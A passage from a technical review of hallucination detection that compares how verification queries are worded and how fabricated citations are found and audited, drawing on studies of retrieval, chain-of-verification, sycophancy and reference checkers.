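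That system, QuCo-RAG, breaks each sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, then checks whether the subject and object ever appear near each other in a training collection of about 4 trillion tokens. If they never do, it searches for only the subject and relation. It doesn't use the model's confidence to choose the query. In the film example, it searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found the right answer. QuCo-RAG beat the best competing method by 5 to 12 points with OLMo 2, though it also differed from FLARE in when it searched.

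FLARE's confidence check would probably miss the Biden error, because Biden and the University of Pennsylvania appear together in many documents. But a detector that searches for every claim does not need this check. It could leave the object out of every query, so that each query is generic regardless of the model's confidence.

Masking by confidence also requires the model's token probabilities, which are not always available. Min and colleagues could not run FLARE with GPT-5-chat because of limits on OpenAI's API. A detector that receives only the finished text could compute probabilities with an open model, but these would reflect the open model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the text.

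When a model's internal activations are available, they can provide a better signal than token probability. Obeso and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise false names from these activations. On long factual answers by the 70B model, the best probe caught 72% of the false names while flagging 10% of the correct ones, compared with 30% for token probability. Probes also worked on text written by other models, typically with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A detector could mask the names that a probe flags when it writes queries, though Obeso and colleagues did not use probes this way.

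### Correct words that masking removes

A word may have a low probability only because the model could phrase the same fact in several ways. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, a model gave about half of its probability to St Basil's Cathedral, the correct answer, but split it between "Saint", "St" and "C". None of the three reached 0.25. If the model had written "Saint", FLARE would have masked a correct word. Yeom and colleagues found this pattern mainly in small models and those without instruction training.

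Losing one word may not matter, but a query can lose so many that it no longer identifies the subject. *Needle in the Web* by Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tests search systems on very vague descriptions. A language model extracted the factual claims from each article used and replaced names and other specifics with expressions such as "someone" or "a certain species". The search system receives three of these masked claims and has to find one page that contains all three.

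The 663 queries come from seven websites, including Wikipedia, CNN and a travel guide. Easy queries use the three claims closest to the article's main topic, and hard ones use the three furthest from it. Wang and colleagues also gave 84 queries to human experts, with 15 minutes for each.

| Searcher | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 27.1% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 30.1% | 13.2% |
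| Perplexity Sonar | 53.6% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Search-R1 | 50.9% | 30.6% | 9.9% |
| DeepResearcher | 57.7% | 27.5% | 12.7% |
| CognitiveKernel-Pro | 16.7% | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| Human experts | 85.7% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The low scores do not show how much masking lowered them, because Wang and colleagues did not test the same claims with the names left in. Claims are masked at all three levels, so the drop from easy to hard reflects how central the claims are to the article. The systems are also much weaker than current ones. Some of their failures had other causes, since the three open-source systems often could not load a page, and CognitiveKernel-Pro looked for the exact wording of the masked claims, which the pages did not contain.

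The task is also harder than a detector's in one respect, because it requires a page that matches all three claims, while a detector can use any page that confirms or refutes its claim. Only seven of almost 4,000 attempts found a valid page other than the intended one.

One query from the benchmark shows how a generic query should work. It describes a paper on whether GPT-5 can read mammograms. The first claim is that GPT-5 "reached a certain percentage" at detecting abnormalities on CMMD, a collection of mammograms. The claim is still searchable because only the number is missing. DeepResearcher searched for the remaining terms, and the top result was the paper itself, whose summary gives the figure as 32.3%.

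The other two claims are that performance in reading mammograms varies "even among certain people" and that "certain models" extend advances in medical imaging. When Search-R1 searched for each of these separately, it found general articles on breast screening and on AI in medicine. Its first search had combined all three claims and included "GPT-5" and "CMMD", but it also returned only general articles. Searching for the first claim alone found a news report about the paper.

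FLARE's masking could produce queries like the two vague ones when a sentence contains several names the model is unsure of. A draft sentence that mentions an obscure film and its obscure director could lose both names, leaving little more than "was directed by". A KnowHalu-style generic query about the director would keep the film's title, even if the model gave it a low probability.

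## Chain-of-Verification: the wording effect without any search

Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) has a language model check its own answer from memory, without retrieving documents. Any effect of naming a doubtful detail in a question must therefore come from the model that answers it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) reported that open questions worked better than yes/no questions, and that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question stated.

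Studies from 2025 and 2026 support only part of this. The wording still affects current models' answers, but some models now reject too many true statements instead of accepting too many false ones.

### Draft, question, answer, revise

CoVe prompts the same model in four steps to draft an answer, write questions that test the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and revise the draft. In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton. The model then asks where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and removes her from the final list.

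The question about Clinton's birthplace has the same form as a generic query. The entity-specific form would be "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"

CoVe works only if the model can recall facts that it got wrong in the draft. Llama 65B, the model in the main experiments, often could. When it listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly.

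### Hiding the draft

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, a single prompt that includes the draft produces both the questions and the answers. The two-step version writes the questions with the draft in the prompt, then answers them all in a second prompt without it. The factored version also leaves the draft out when answering, but gives each question its own prompt so the answers cannot influence each other. The last variant extends the factored version by having the model compare each answer with the draft before revising the draft.

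| Method | Birthplace lists (precision) | Category lists (precision) | Short answers (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored with cross-check | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and F1 combines it with the share of expected answers that the model found. FActScore is the share of a biography's facts that an automatic checker finds support for. The category lists are responses to requests such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films".

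Hiding the draft improved the score on all four tasks. The two-step and factored versions did about equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the draft, not from separating the questions. On biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 points, while the cross-check added 7.7 even though it shows the model the draft again. The draft can cause errors when the model recalls facts, but it is needed for finding contradictions.

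The birthplace lists also allow a rough estimate of detection rates. The two-step version cut the wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68 and the right names from 0.59 to 0.38. If revision only removed names, this would mean a TPR of 77% and a TNR of 64%, compared with 67% and 69% for the joint version. But revision sometimes adds names. The 56 drafts also contained only about 33 right names in total, so the difference in TNR is about two names.

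### Yes/no questions and open questions

In the factored version, a false detail from the draft can still reach the answering prompt through the question, because the model has to see the draft when it writes the questions. If it writes "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", the answering prompt contains the false birthplace even though the draft is hidden.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three forms of question on the 55 category lists: open questions written by the model, yes/no questions written by the model, and a fixed yes/no template for checking whether each item answered the original question. They scored each form by precision.

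| Verification questions | Draft in view (joint) | Draft hidden (factored) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did better than the model's yes/no questions only when the draft was hidden from the model. This makes sense if the model could read the doubtful claim in the draft whenever it was visible.

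That advantage of 0.03 is too small to be convincing. The factored version's final lists contained about 112 items in total, so a precision of 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.04. The paper's counts of right and wrong items for this version also give a precision of 0.25 rather than the reported 0.22, a discrepancy as large as the advantage.

The paper's examples are clearer, though they come from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rather than Llama. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 as the birth date of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida. When asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it answered yes and repeated the wrong date. It also correctly gave Washington as the birthplace of John F. Kennedy Jr., but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it answered yes and then named a hospital in Washington. ChatGPT had no draft or search result to copy from, so the false detail must have come from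 the question. Dhuliawala and colleagues present these examples as anecdotes and do not report how often such errors occurred.

### The same facts asked both ways in 2026

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked newer models, without search, about stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, they asked the model to answer an open question, confirm the true value, and reject a slightly altered one. The figures are percentages averaged over the three kinds of fact.

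| Model | Open question answered correctly | True value accepted | False value rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 |

All of these models except Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at accepting true values than at rejecting false ones, so they still leaned towards agreement. More reasoning made this bias worse in the GPT models. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of the true values but rejected only 43% of the false ones.

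Davidson and colleagues conclude that models can often verify facts that they cannot produce, but this does not make yes/no questions better for detecting errors. Suppose, for example, that a detector asked Gemini 3 Flash the open question and compared its answer with the claim. The detector would accept 62% of the true values, the ones the model can recall. It would flag nearly all the false ones, because even a wrong answer would rarely match the altered value. Its average accuracy on true and false values would be about 81%, almost the same as the 82% for yes/no questions, but its TPR would be much higher and its TNR much lower.

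KnowHalu's generic queries shifted the two rates in the same direction, and part of the shift remained when every query got the same passages. The Gemini calculation overstates how well open questions would work in a real detector, because the false values were random alterations. If the checking model had learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, the open question would miss it too.

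### False claims with search available

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after the models were trained, such as which club a footballer plays for. They presented each fact as an open question and as a claim to check that gave either the current or the outdated value. In the controlled runs, every search for a given fact returned the same ten results, so the wording could affect which pages a model opened but not which pages the search found.

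For five of the seven model setups, accuracy on open questions and on claims differed by no more than three points. The other two setups were Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning. It scored 92.0% on open questions and 77.2% on claims without reasoning, and 89.6% and 77.5% with it. These scores exclude abstentions, and the claims included both true and false ones.

A separate test used only false claims, each of which named an athlete's former club. The table shows how often three models accepted them.

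| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, pages on request | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Search results made Qwen3-8B accept far more false claims than it did without evidence, probably because many result snippets still gave the old club. Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures. When Walters and colleagues put the right page in the prompt, Gemma and gpt-oss-20b almost stopped accepting false claims, even though the question still named the wrong club.

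GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, scored 97.5% on claims and 93.5% on open questions using its own live web search. One of its errors shows how a name can affect both the search and the verdict. Enrique Lores had taken over as PayPal's CEO in March 2026. When asked that August whether Alex Chriss was the CEO, Luna searched PayPal's website for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article.

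### Models that reject too much

Other recent studies find the opposite error. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) had models judge whether the assumptions behind questions were true or false. One of their test sets, SynQA², creates false assumptions by replacing names in Wikidata facts with those of other real entities. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92.3% of the false assumptions and accepted 74.0% of the true ones. With web search, it rejected 93.7% of the false assumptions and accepted 76.3% of the true ones.

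On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false assumptions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues explain that models reject assumptions they cannot prove. The task offered no "inconclusive" option, which probably made this worse. They also estimate that only about 13% of real user questions contain a false assumption, so a checker this strict would reject many more true assumptions than false ones.

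Yes/no wording can favour "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts to classify. In English, when a yes/no question replaced a choice between two labels, the models chose the second label, now "no", 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when Braun asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction of the bias depends on the model, and that some current models still strongly favour one answer.

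### How firmly the question assumes the answer

A neutral request to check a claim is an easier test than a request to support it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, worded about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Reasoning models from 2025 failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article.

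Models that resist one leading phrase may still be swayed by another. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna. Newer models tended to agree less with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the plain question. But when the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. These choices have no correct answer, so the results may not hold for factual questions.

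How well a model can check the claim also matters. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models an open question, then had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer three times. The models gave in on 1.3% of easily checked facts and 29.7% of hard logic puzzles. They gave in on 3.5% of the hard puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those they could not. The models had answered the question themselves before the user pushed back, whereas a detector's judge usually has not answered it before checking a claim.

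The 2023 finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Current models do not generally answer yes to a question containing a false detail, and they rarely do so on well-known facts. A leading question can still change the verdict when the model is uncertain, but whether the model accepts or rejects more claims as a result depends on the model and the prompt.

### Open questions that assume too much

An open question can also contain a false premise. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about invented terms and names. At its low reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b treated an invented term as real 4% of the time when asked whether it exists, and 73% of the time when asked where it was discovered or took place. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 3% of the time when asked whether the term exists and 35% of the time when asked what it means.

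The question "Who wrote this paper?" avoids naming an author who may be wrong, but it still assumes that the paper exists. If the title may be invented, a yes/no question about whether the paper exists is safer. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps with invented names, probably because no results match them.

### What the judge sees

A detector that uses a generic search query can still let the doubtful name affect the verdict. The query "Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?" keeps "Joy Williams" out of the search. But if the detector then prompts the judge with "Did Joy Williams compose the score?", the judge sees the name before reaching a verdict. FLARE's generated questions likewise keep doubtful names out of the search only.

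One possible remedy is to adapt the factored version of CoVe with its cross-check. One call to the model could answer the open question from the retrieved passages, without the claim in its prompt, and a second call could compare that answer with the claim. This requires an extra call and may reject some correct claims, for example if the passages name only one of two composers.

Changing the judge's instructions may also help. In a test without search, Luna accepted false claims 17.5 percentage points less often when Walters and colleagues required a fixed answer line instead of free prose. Most of their answer lines allowed "cannot verify". *SWAY* (2026) reports that directly telling models to resist a user's assumption did not work reliably and sometimes backfired. When the models were told to reason first about what would follow if the assumption were different, its influence on their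 yes/no answers fell to near zero in most models tested.

The wording of the judge's question probably matters most when the search has found little. Gemma accepted half of the 50 false claims when given no evidence, but none when given the right page. If the query returns pages about the wrong person, the judge has little relevant evidence for answering a leading question.

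## Fabricated citations and other invented names: when the exact name is the right query

A detector can leave a doubtful name out of its query if the rest of the claim is enough to find the right page, but not if the doubt is about whether the named thing exists. When a model cites a paper that nobody wrote, a generic query about the subject returns real papers, which don't show whether the cited one exists. The detector has to search for the exact title, and an empty result is then evidence that the model made it up.

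If a search for a paper's exact title finds nothing, that is strong evidence of fabrication when a chatbot has just produced the title, but weak evidence when the title comes from a published bibliography, where nearly all references are real. The evidence disappears once other people have repeated the invented name online.

### Checking one reference

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references in computing education research. A 2025 paper cited "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36 to 42 of the 2020 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference. They found no paper with that title. An index could have missed it, but no article in those proceedings begins on page 36. The supposed author, Andrew Luxton-Reilly, is a real researcher and one of the study's authors.

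Asking what begins on page 36 of the proceedings is effectively a generic query because it leaves out the doubtful title. The answer is stronger evidence than the empty title search because the proceedings are a complete list, whereas no index covers all research.

The same paper cited "Conversing with Copilot: Exploring Prompt Engineering for Solving CS1 Problems Using Natural Language". A title search finds this paper because the title is real, but the citation gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023 and names the wrong three authors. Denny and colleagues found no sign that those three had ever published together. A checker can catch these errors only by comparing the other fields.

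Many searches find something close but not identical. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, told their annotators to accept a title if the difference could be an ordinary human error. They agreed on these examples:

| Title from the model | Closest real title | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of Computation: Design and Practise | Theory of Computation | Invented |
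| Cryptography through quantum lenses | Cryptography through quantum lenses: an insightful parody | Invented |
| Cryptography through quantum lenses: insightful parody | Cryptography through quantum lenses: an insightful parody | Real |
| Effective Classification using Negative Mining (ECNM) | ECNM: Effective Classification with Negative Mining | Real |

The second verdict is debatable, because people often drop subtitles. The matching program that Denny and colleagues used accepted a main title without the subtitle.

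Differences in the authors' names are common too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the electronic copy was wrong, and another 188 were acceptable variants. Only 225 had a substantive error in the author list, most often a missing name. The researchers therefore called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and it contained demonstrably false information.

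A citation to a US court decision usually gives the case name and the volume and page where the decision is printed, so a checker can search once by name and once by number, then see whether both lead to the same decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Looking up the number alone leads to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

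An existence check also needs a search that can return no results. A dense retriever always returns its closest passages, so checkers tend to search for exact phrases, measure spelling similarity or look up identifiers instead.

### Asking the model whether the paper exists

Agrawal and colleagues asked each of six language models for five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched for every title in quotation marks on Bing and labelled it hallucinated if there were no results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One gave the same labels as the Bing test for all 100, and the other three for 99 each. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented, as were 76.7% of those from Llama 2 13B, the worst model.

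They then tested whether the models could recognise their own inventions without a search. For the direct question, they asked the model ten times whether a paper with the title exists and took the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect question, they asked the model in three separate sessions who wrote the paper, then had it rate how much the lists of authors overlapped.

The indirect question is worded as if the paper exists, and this kind of wording led models to accept invented terms in Jung and Gonen's tests. The method can still work when the model accepts a fake paper, as long as the model makes up different authors each time.

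For GPT-4, the best direct question had an AUC of 0.887 and the indirect one 0.878, too close to tell which is better. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question did better. Averaging the two kinds of score gave the best result for every model, though neither kind worked well for the smallest Llama models.

Both methods missed some plausible inventions. Direct questions often failed on titles of the form "A survey on X" when no survey of X existed. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. All three times, it named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The indirect method could also reject real papers whose authors the model could not recall.

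These models are old, and the study's labels came from a search engine. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a publication index works better for anyone who only wants to detect invented references.

### When an empty result means little

The meaning of a failed search depends on how common inventions are. Let p be the share of references that are invented, and m the share of real references that the search misses. If the search never finds an invented reference, then

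P(invented | not found) = p / [p + (1 − p) × m]

Suppose the search misses 5% of real references. In 2023, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented, so a title the search didn't find had a 95% chance of being invented. In a published bibliography where 0.14% of titles are invented, the chance is only 3%.

The second value of p comes from *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which re-examined the references in 50 survey papers on language models. The paper's first version reported that 17.0% of the citations could not be resolved and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. None of the 939 citations behind that figure turned out to be fabricated. One of the errors was in the program that read DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. It copied extra text after the identifier, so valid DOIs failed to resolve.

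In the second attempt, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' source files, never counted a failed lookup as proof of fabrication, and reviewed unresolved cases by hand. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first program had extracted no citations.

A miss rate of 5% is realistic for a first search. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references by title in two large indexes and matched 95.1%. Most of the unmatched references were not invented. Removing non-academic entries, such as news articles, cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and correcting titles the program had misread cut it to 1.54%. They then looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. Janse van Rensburg (2025) tested a different system with three databases, and it verified an average of 91.7% of the references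 in published PLOS papers.

Coverage is worse for some kinds of work. Zhao and colleagues mention non-English journals, niche venues, heavily mathematical papers and fields whose citations omit titles. Very new papers may not be indexed yet. In law, Liu and colleagues attribute some of their checkers' errors to the difficulty of getting court data without a commercial subscription.

Even the references in an audit of fake references can fail this kind of check. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* wrote that the audit it covers, published in *The Lancet*, had ten references, and that the journal's Google Scholar links for two of them returned no match.

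### How often the checkers are wrong

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 that were invented or had other problems, such as wrong authors or identifiers. Their counts give these rates, with the TPR covering all 33:

| Tool | TPR | TNR |
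|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 72% |

At RefChecker's rate, a paper with 50 sound references would get about 25 flags. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. HalRef may have scored low partly because it is designed for the layout of one family of conferences. Still, every tool flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading PDFs and gaps in the databases, among other things. General language models also make this mistake when used as checkers. The Decoder reports that in tests for another tool, CiteAudit, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

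Legal checkers also raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues altered citations, quotations or summaries of rulings in 500 excerpts from court briefs, and added 300 AI-written summaries of rulings. GPT-5, with legal database search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. Some of the other flags may have been real mistakes, since the checker also found errors in briefs written before language models were in use. It reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but caught only 52.8% of wrong page references.

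### Why audits disagree

Because individual lookups are unreliable, Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented without trying to identify which ones. They took the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use as the normal rate of failed searches, and attributed the later increase to hallucination. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for working papers in fields such as social science and law. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections in 2025. The estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more real works that the indexes do not cover.

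The audit in *The Lancet* took a stricter approach to PubMed Central. As Badalova and Mayr describe it, Topaz and colleagues followed the DOI or PubMed number attached to each reference and checked whether the record it led to matched the reference. If it didn't, they searched for the title in other databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 1 in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 1 in 370 for the same library.

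Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* figure is an average over three years in which the problem was growing. The search method probably matters more, because the *Lancet* check left out invented references that had no identifier. *Practical Neurology* adds that the audit's validation estimated how many of its flags were correct, but not how many invented references the audit missed.

Counts for a single conference can also differ. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its software flagged references that it could not find on the web or in academic databases. Its staff then checked each one by hand and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned.

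In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the same conference with RefChecker and found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one paper in twenty. This is about five times GPTZero's rate, even though GPTZero counted papers with only one bad reference. Russinovich and colleagues ignored wrong years and small differences in names but counted substantially wrong author lists. RefChecker flagged many sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test, which is a reason for caution, though some of those flags may have been milder warnings.

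Audits with a manual final step still show a clear rise in fabricated citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences. It compared cited titles with a database, allowing for small differences, and then searched the web by hand for those without a match. Denny and colleagues cite its results as 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.3%) and 275 in 2025 (2.6%). In their own field, they confirmed 3 hallucinated references at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers were affected.

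Liu and colleagues combined their own research with public datasets and identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations against CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

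A false citation does not prove that a language model wrote it. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions on AI errors, lists a filing by the insurer Liberty Mutual with entirely wrong names, dates and citation numbers. The court later accepted a technical audit that suggested the errors came from a person.

### Invented names that enter an index

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited nonexistent court decisions. He attached the text of one fake decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported the text with the opinion and turned the fake decision's citations into links to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

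Both databases now put a warning on opinions that discuss fabricated citations and try not to link those citations. They have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation number, which could make the fake look genuine to anyone who checks only that the link works.

A search for the *Varghese* case now finds pages that mention it because it is fake. A rule that treats any exact match as proof of existence, like the one Agrawal and colleagues used with Bing, would count the case as real. Their rule could also fail on their own data, because they printed dozens of invented titles in an appendix and an exact search for one of them may now return their paper. The judge model therefore has to read the pages it finds, and a mention of a title should count for less than a copy of the work.

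Scholarly indexes have the same problem on a larger scale. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. Their check accepted any title that several papers had cited. This avoids flagging real works that no database covers, but it would also accept an invented title that several authors had copied. Peer review removes few of these references. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version.

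If a model recommends a made-up software package, such as pandas-pro, anyone can publish a package under that name, including someone who wants to spread malicious code. An existence check would then correctly find that pandas-pro exists, but the recommendation would be more dangerous than before.

### Whether a real name belongs in the sentence

A real name can still be wrong where the model used it, as Joy Williams is in the claim about *Star Wars*. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label names, dates and citations as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They instructed it to accept an item only if it exists and is correct in the context of the sentence.

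Obeso and colleagues then treated "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so an item counted as false if the search was inconclusive. This probably contributed to the labeller's false alarms on correct items. A single label also doesn't show whether an item is invented or real but misplaced.

A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be about ten points higher or lower. The labeller missed some planted errors because it did not pick them out for checking or because they dropped out before the labels were compared. It labelled the remaining 729 correctly. The planted errors were changes to facts from Wikipedia, and Obeso and colleagues expect them to be easier to verify than natural hallucinations.

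*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions. It tests chatbots that play the part of a person, for instance as stand-ins for human participants in research. It picks out the places, institutions and other things that the chatbot mentions. It then writes some claims that a thing exists, such as "California is a real location", and others that state a relation between things, such as "Chase Center is located in San Francisco". For Joy Williams, the claim of existence would be true and the claim of a relation false.

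A search for the right name can still find the wrong thing, so PICON also asks the chatbot whether the result is what the chatbot meant. If a chatbot says that it taught a course called CS 161, for example, PICON asks whether this is the computer security course at Berkeley. The score excludes claims that the chatbot does not confirm.

Unlike Obeso and colleagues, Kim and colleagues do not count missing evidence against the chatbot. Their judge can label a claim "not enough information", and such claims carry no penalty. This protects people and chatbots that mention obscure but real places. But it also lets a chatbot invent a school that appears nowhere online without losing points, unless the search finds contradicting evidence, such as a complete list of the town's schools that does not include it.

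## JointCQ and other recent detectors that learn or revise their queries

Most search-based detectors of 2025 and 2026 let a language model write the query and give it no rule for handling the doubtful detail. Some use a model trained on examples of good queries, a few search with the user's own question, and others let the model search again when the first results are inconclusive.

Nearly all of these studies report only how well the whole system works, so it is hard to judge the queries from their scores. The exception is *JointCQ*, in which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran their detector with the queries it had generated, then with each claim as its own query, and changed nothing else. With the generated queries, the detector caught about 50 more hallucinated sentences and was almost as accurate on the correct ones.

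### Writing claims and queries in one step

JointCQ takes a question and an answer, lists the claims, and writes one query for each claim in the same output. It sends each query to Google and passes the top ten snippets to a judge, the open model Qwen3-14B.

Xu and colleagues made training data by having four small models answer 4,000 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted claims from the answers, wrote a query for each claim, and then checked its own output. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,800 examples that passed this check.

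The check applied three criteria to each query:

- **Relevance:** the query addresses the claim's content, implications or assumptions.
- **Conciseness:** it is clear and has one focus.
- **Usability:** it is natural language that should work well in Google.

None of these detectors keeps the doubtful detail out of its queries. For the false claim that Johann Strauss II is Mozart's father, Xu and colleagues give the generic query "Who is Mozart's father?" as one that passes. Their failing example, "Who is Johann Strauss II's father?", contains the wrong name, but it fails because it asks about the wrong man's father. The entity-specific query "Is Johann Strauss II Mozart's father?" would also meet all three criteria as written.

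Still, the criteria may favour generic queries indirectly. One claim lists several things that vines and grapes symbolise in Christianity. A query about what they symbolise passes, while a query that repeats the claim's list and is too long fails. Another claim describes the philosopher Auguste Comte's view of reason. "What was Comte's view on the role of reason in acquiring knowledge?" passes, and a string of keywords from the claim fails. In all three examples, only the rejected query includes the detail under test.

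However, the filter probably had little influence, because 98.2% of the queries passed on conciseness and 99.4% on usability. If the trained model tends to write generic queries, it more likely learned to do so from Qwen3-32B's queries. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the trained model's queries repeat the doubtful detail.

### Replacing the query with the claim

The test of query wording used 1,876 sentences from ANAH, a bilingual collection of model answers with a label for each sentence. Searching with the claims lowered the F1 score by 4.82 points. That alone does not show whether the TPR or the precision of the flags changed, but the number of hallucinated sentences that the detector caught follows from the accuracy and the F1 score:

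errors = sentences × (1 − accuracy)

caught = F1 × errors / [2 × (1 − F1)]

Applying this to the published scores gives:

| Search query | Hallucinated sentences flagged | Correct sentences not flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated query | 498 | 972 | 406 |
| The claim itself | 448 | 971 | 457 |

The generated queries therefore raised the TPR and left the TNR practically unchanged, whereas switching to generic queries in KnowHalu lowered the TNR by four to five points. There is no sign here that searching with correct details helped to confirm correct sentences. One possible reason is that ten Google snippets are more likely than two Wikipedia passages to include the confirmation even when the query leaves out those details.

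This is better evidence about retrieval than KnowHalu's comparison. The judge's prompt contains the claim and the snippets but not the query, so the query's wording could affect the verdict only through the search results. Each claim also got one search in both runs, whereas RARR's generated questions probably led to more searches than its sentence queries.

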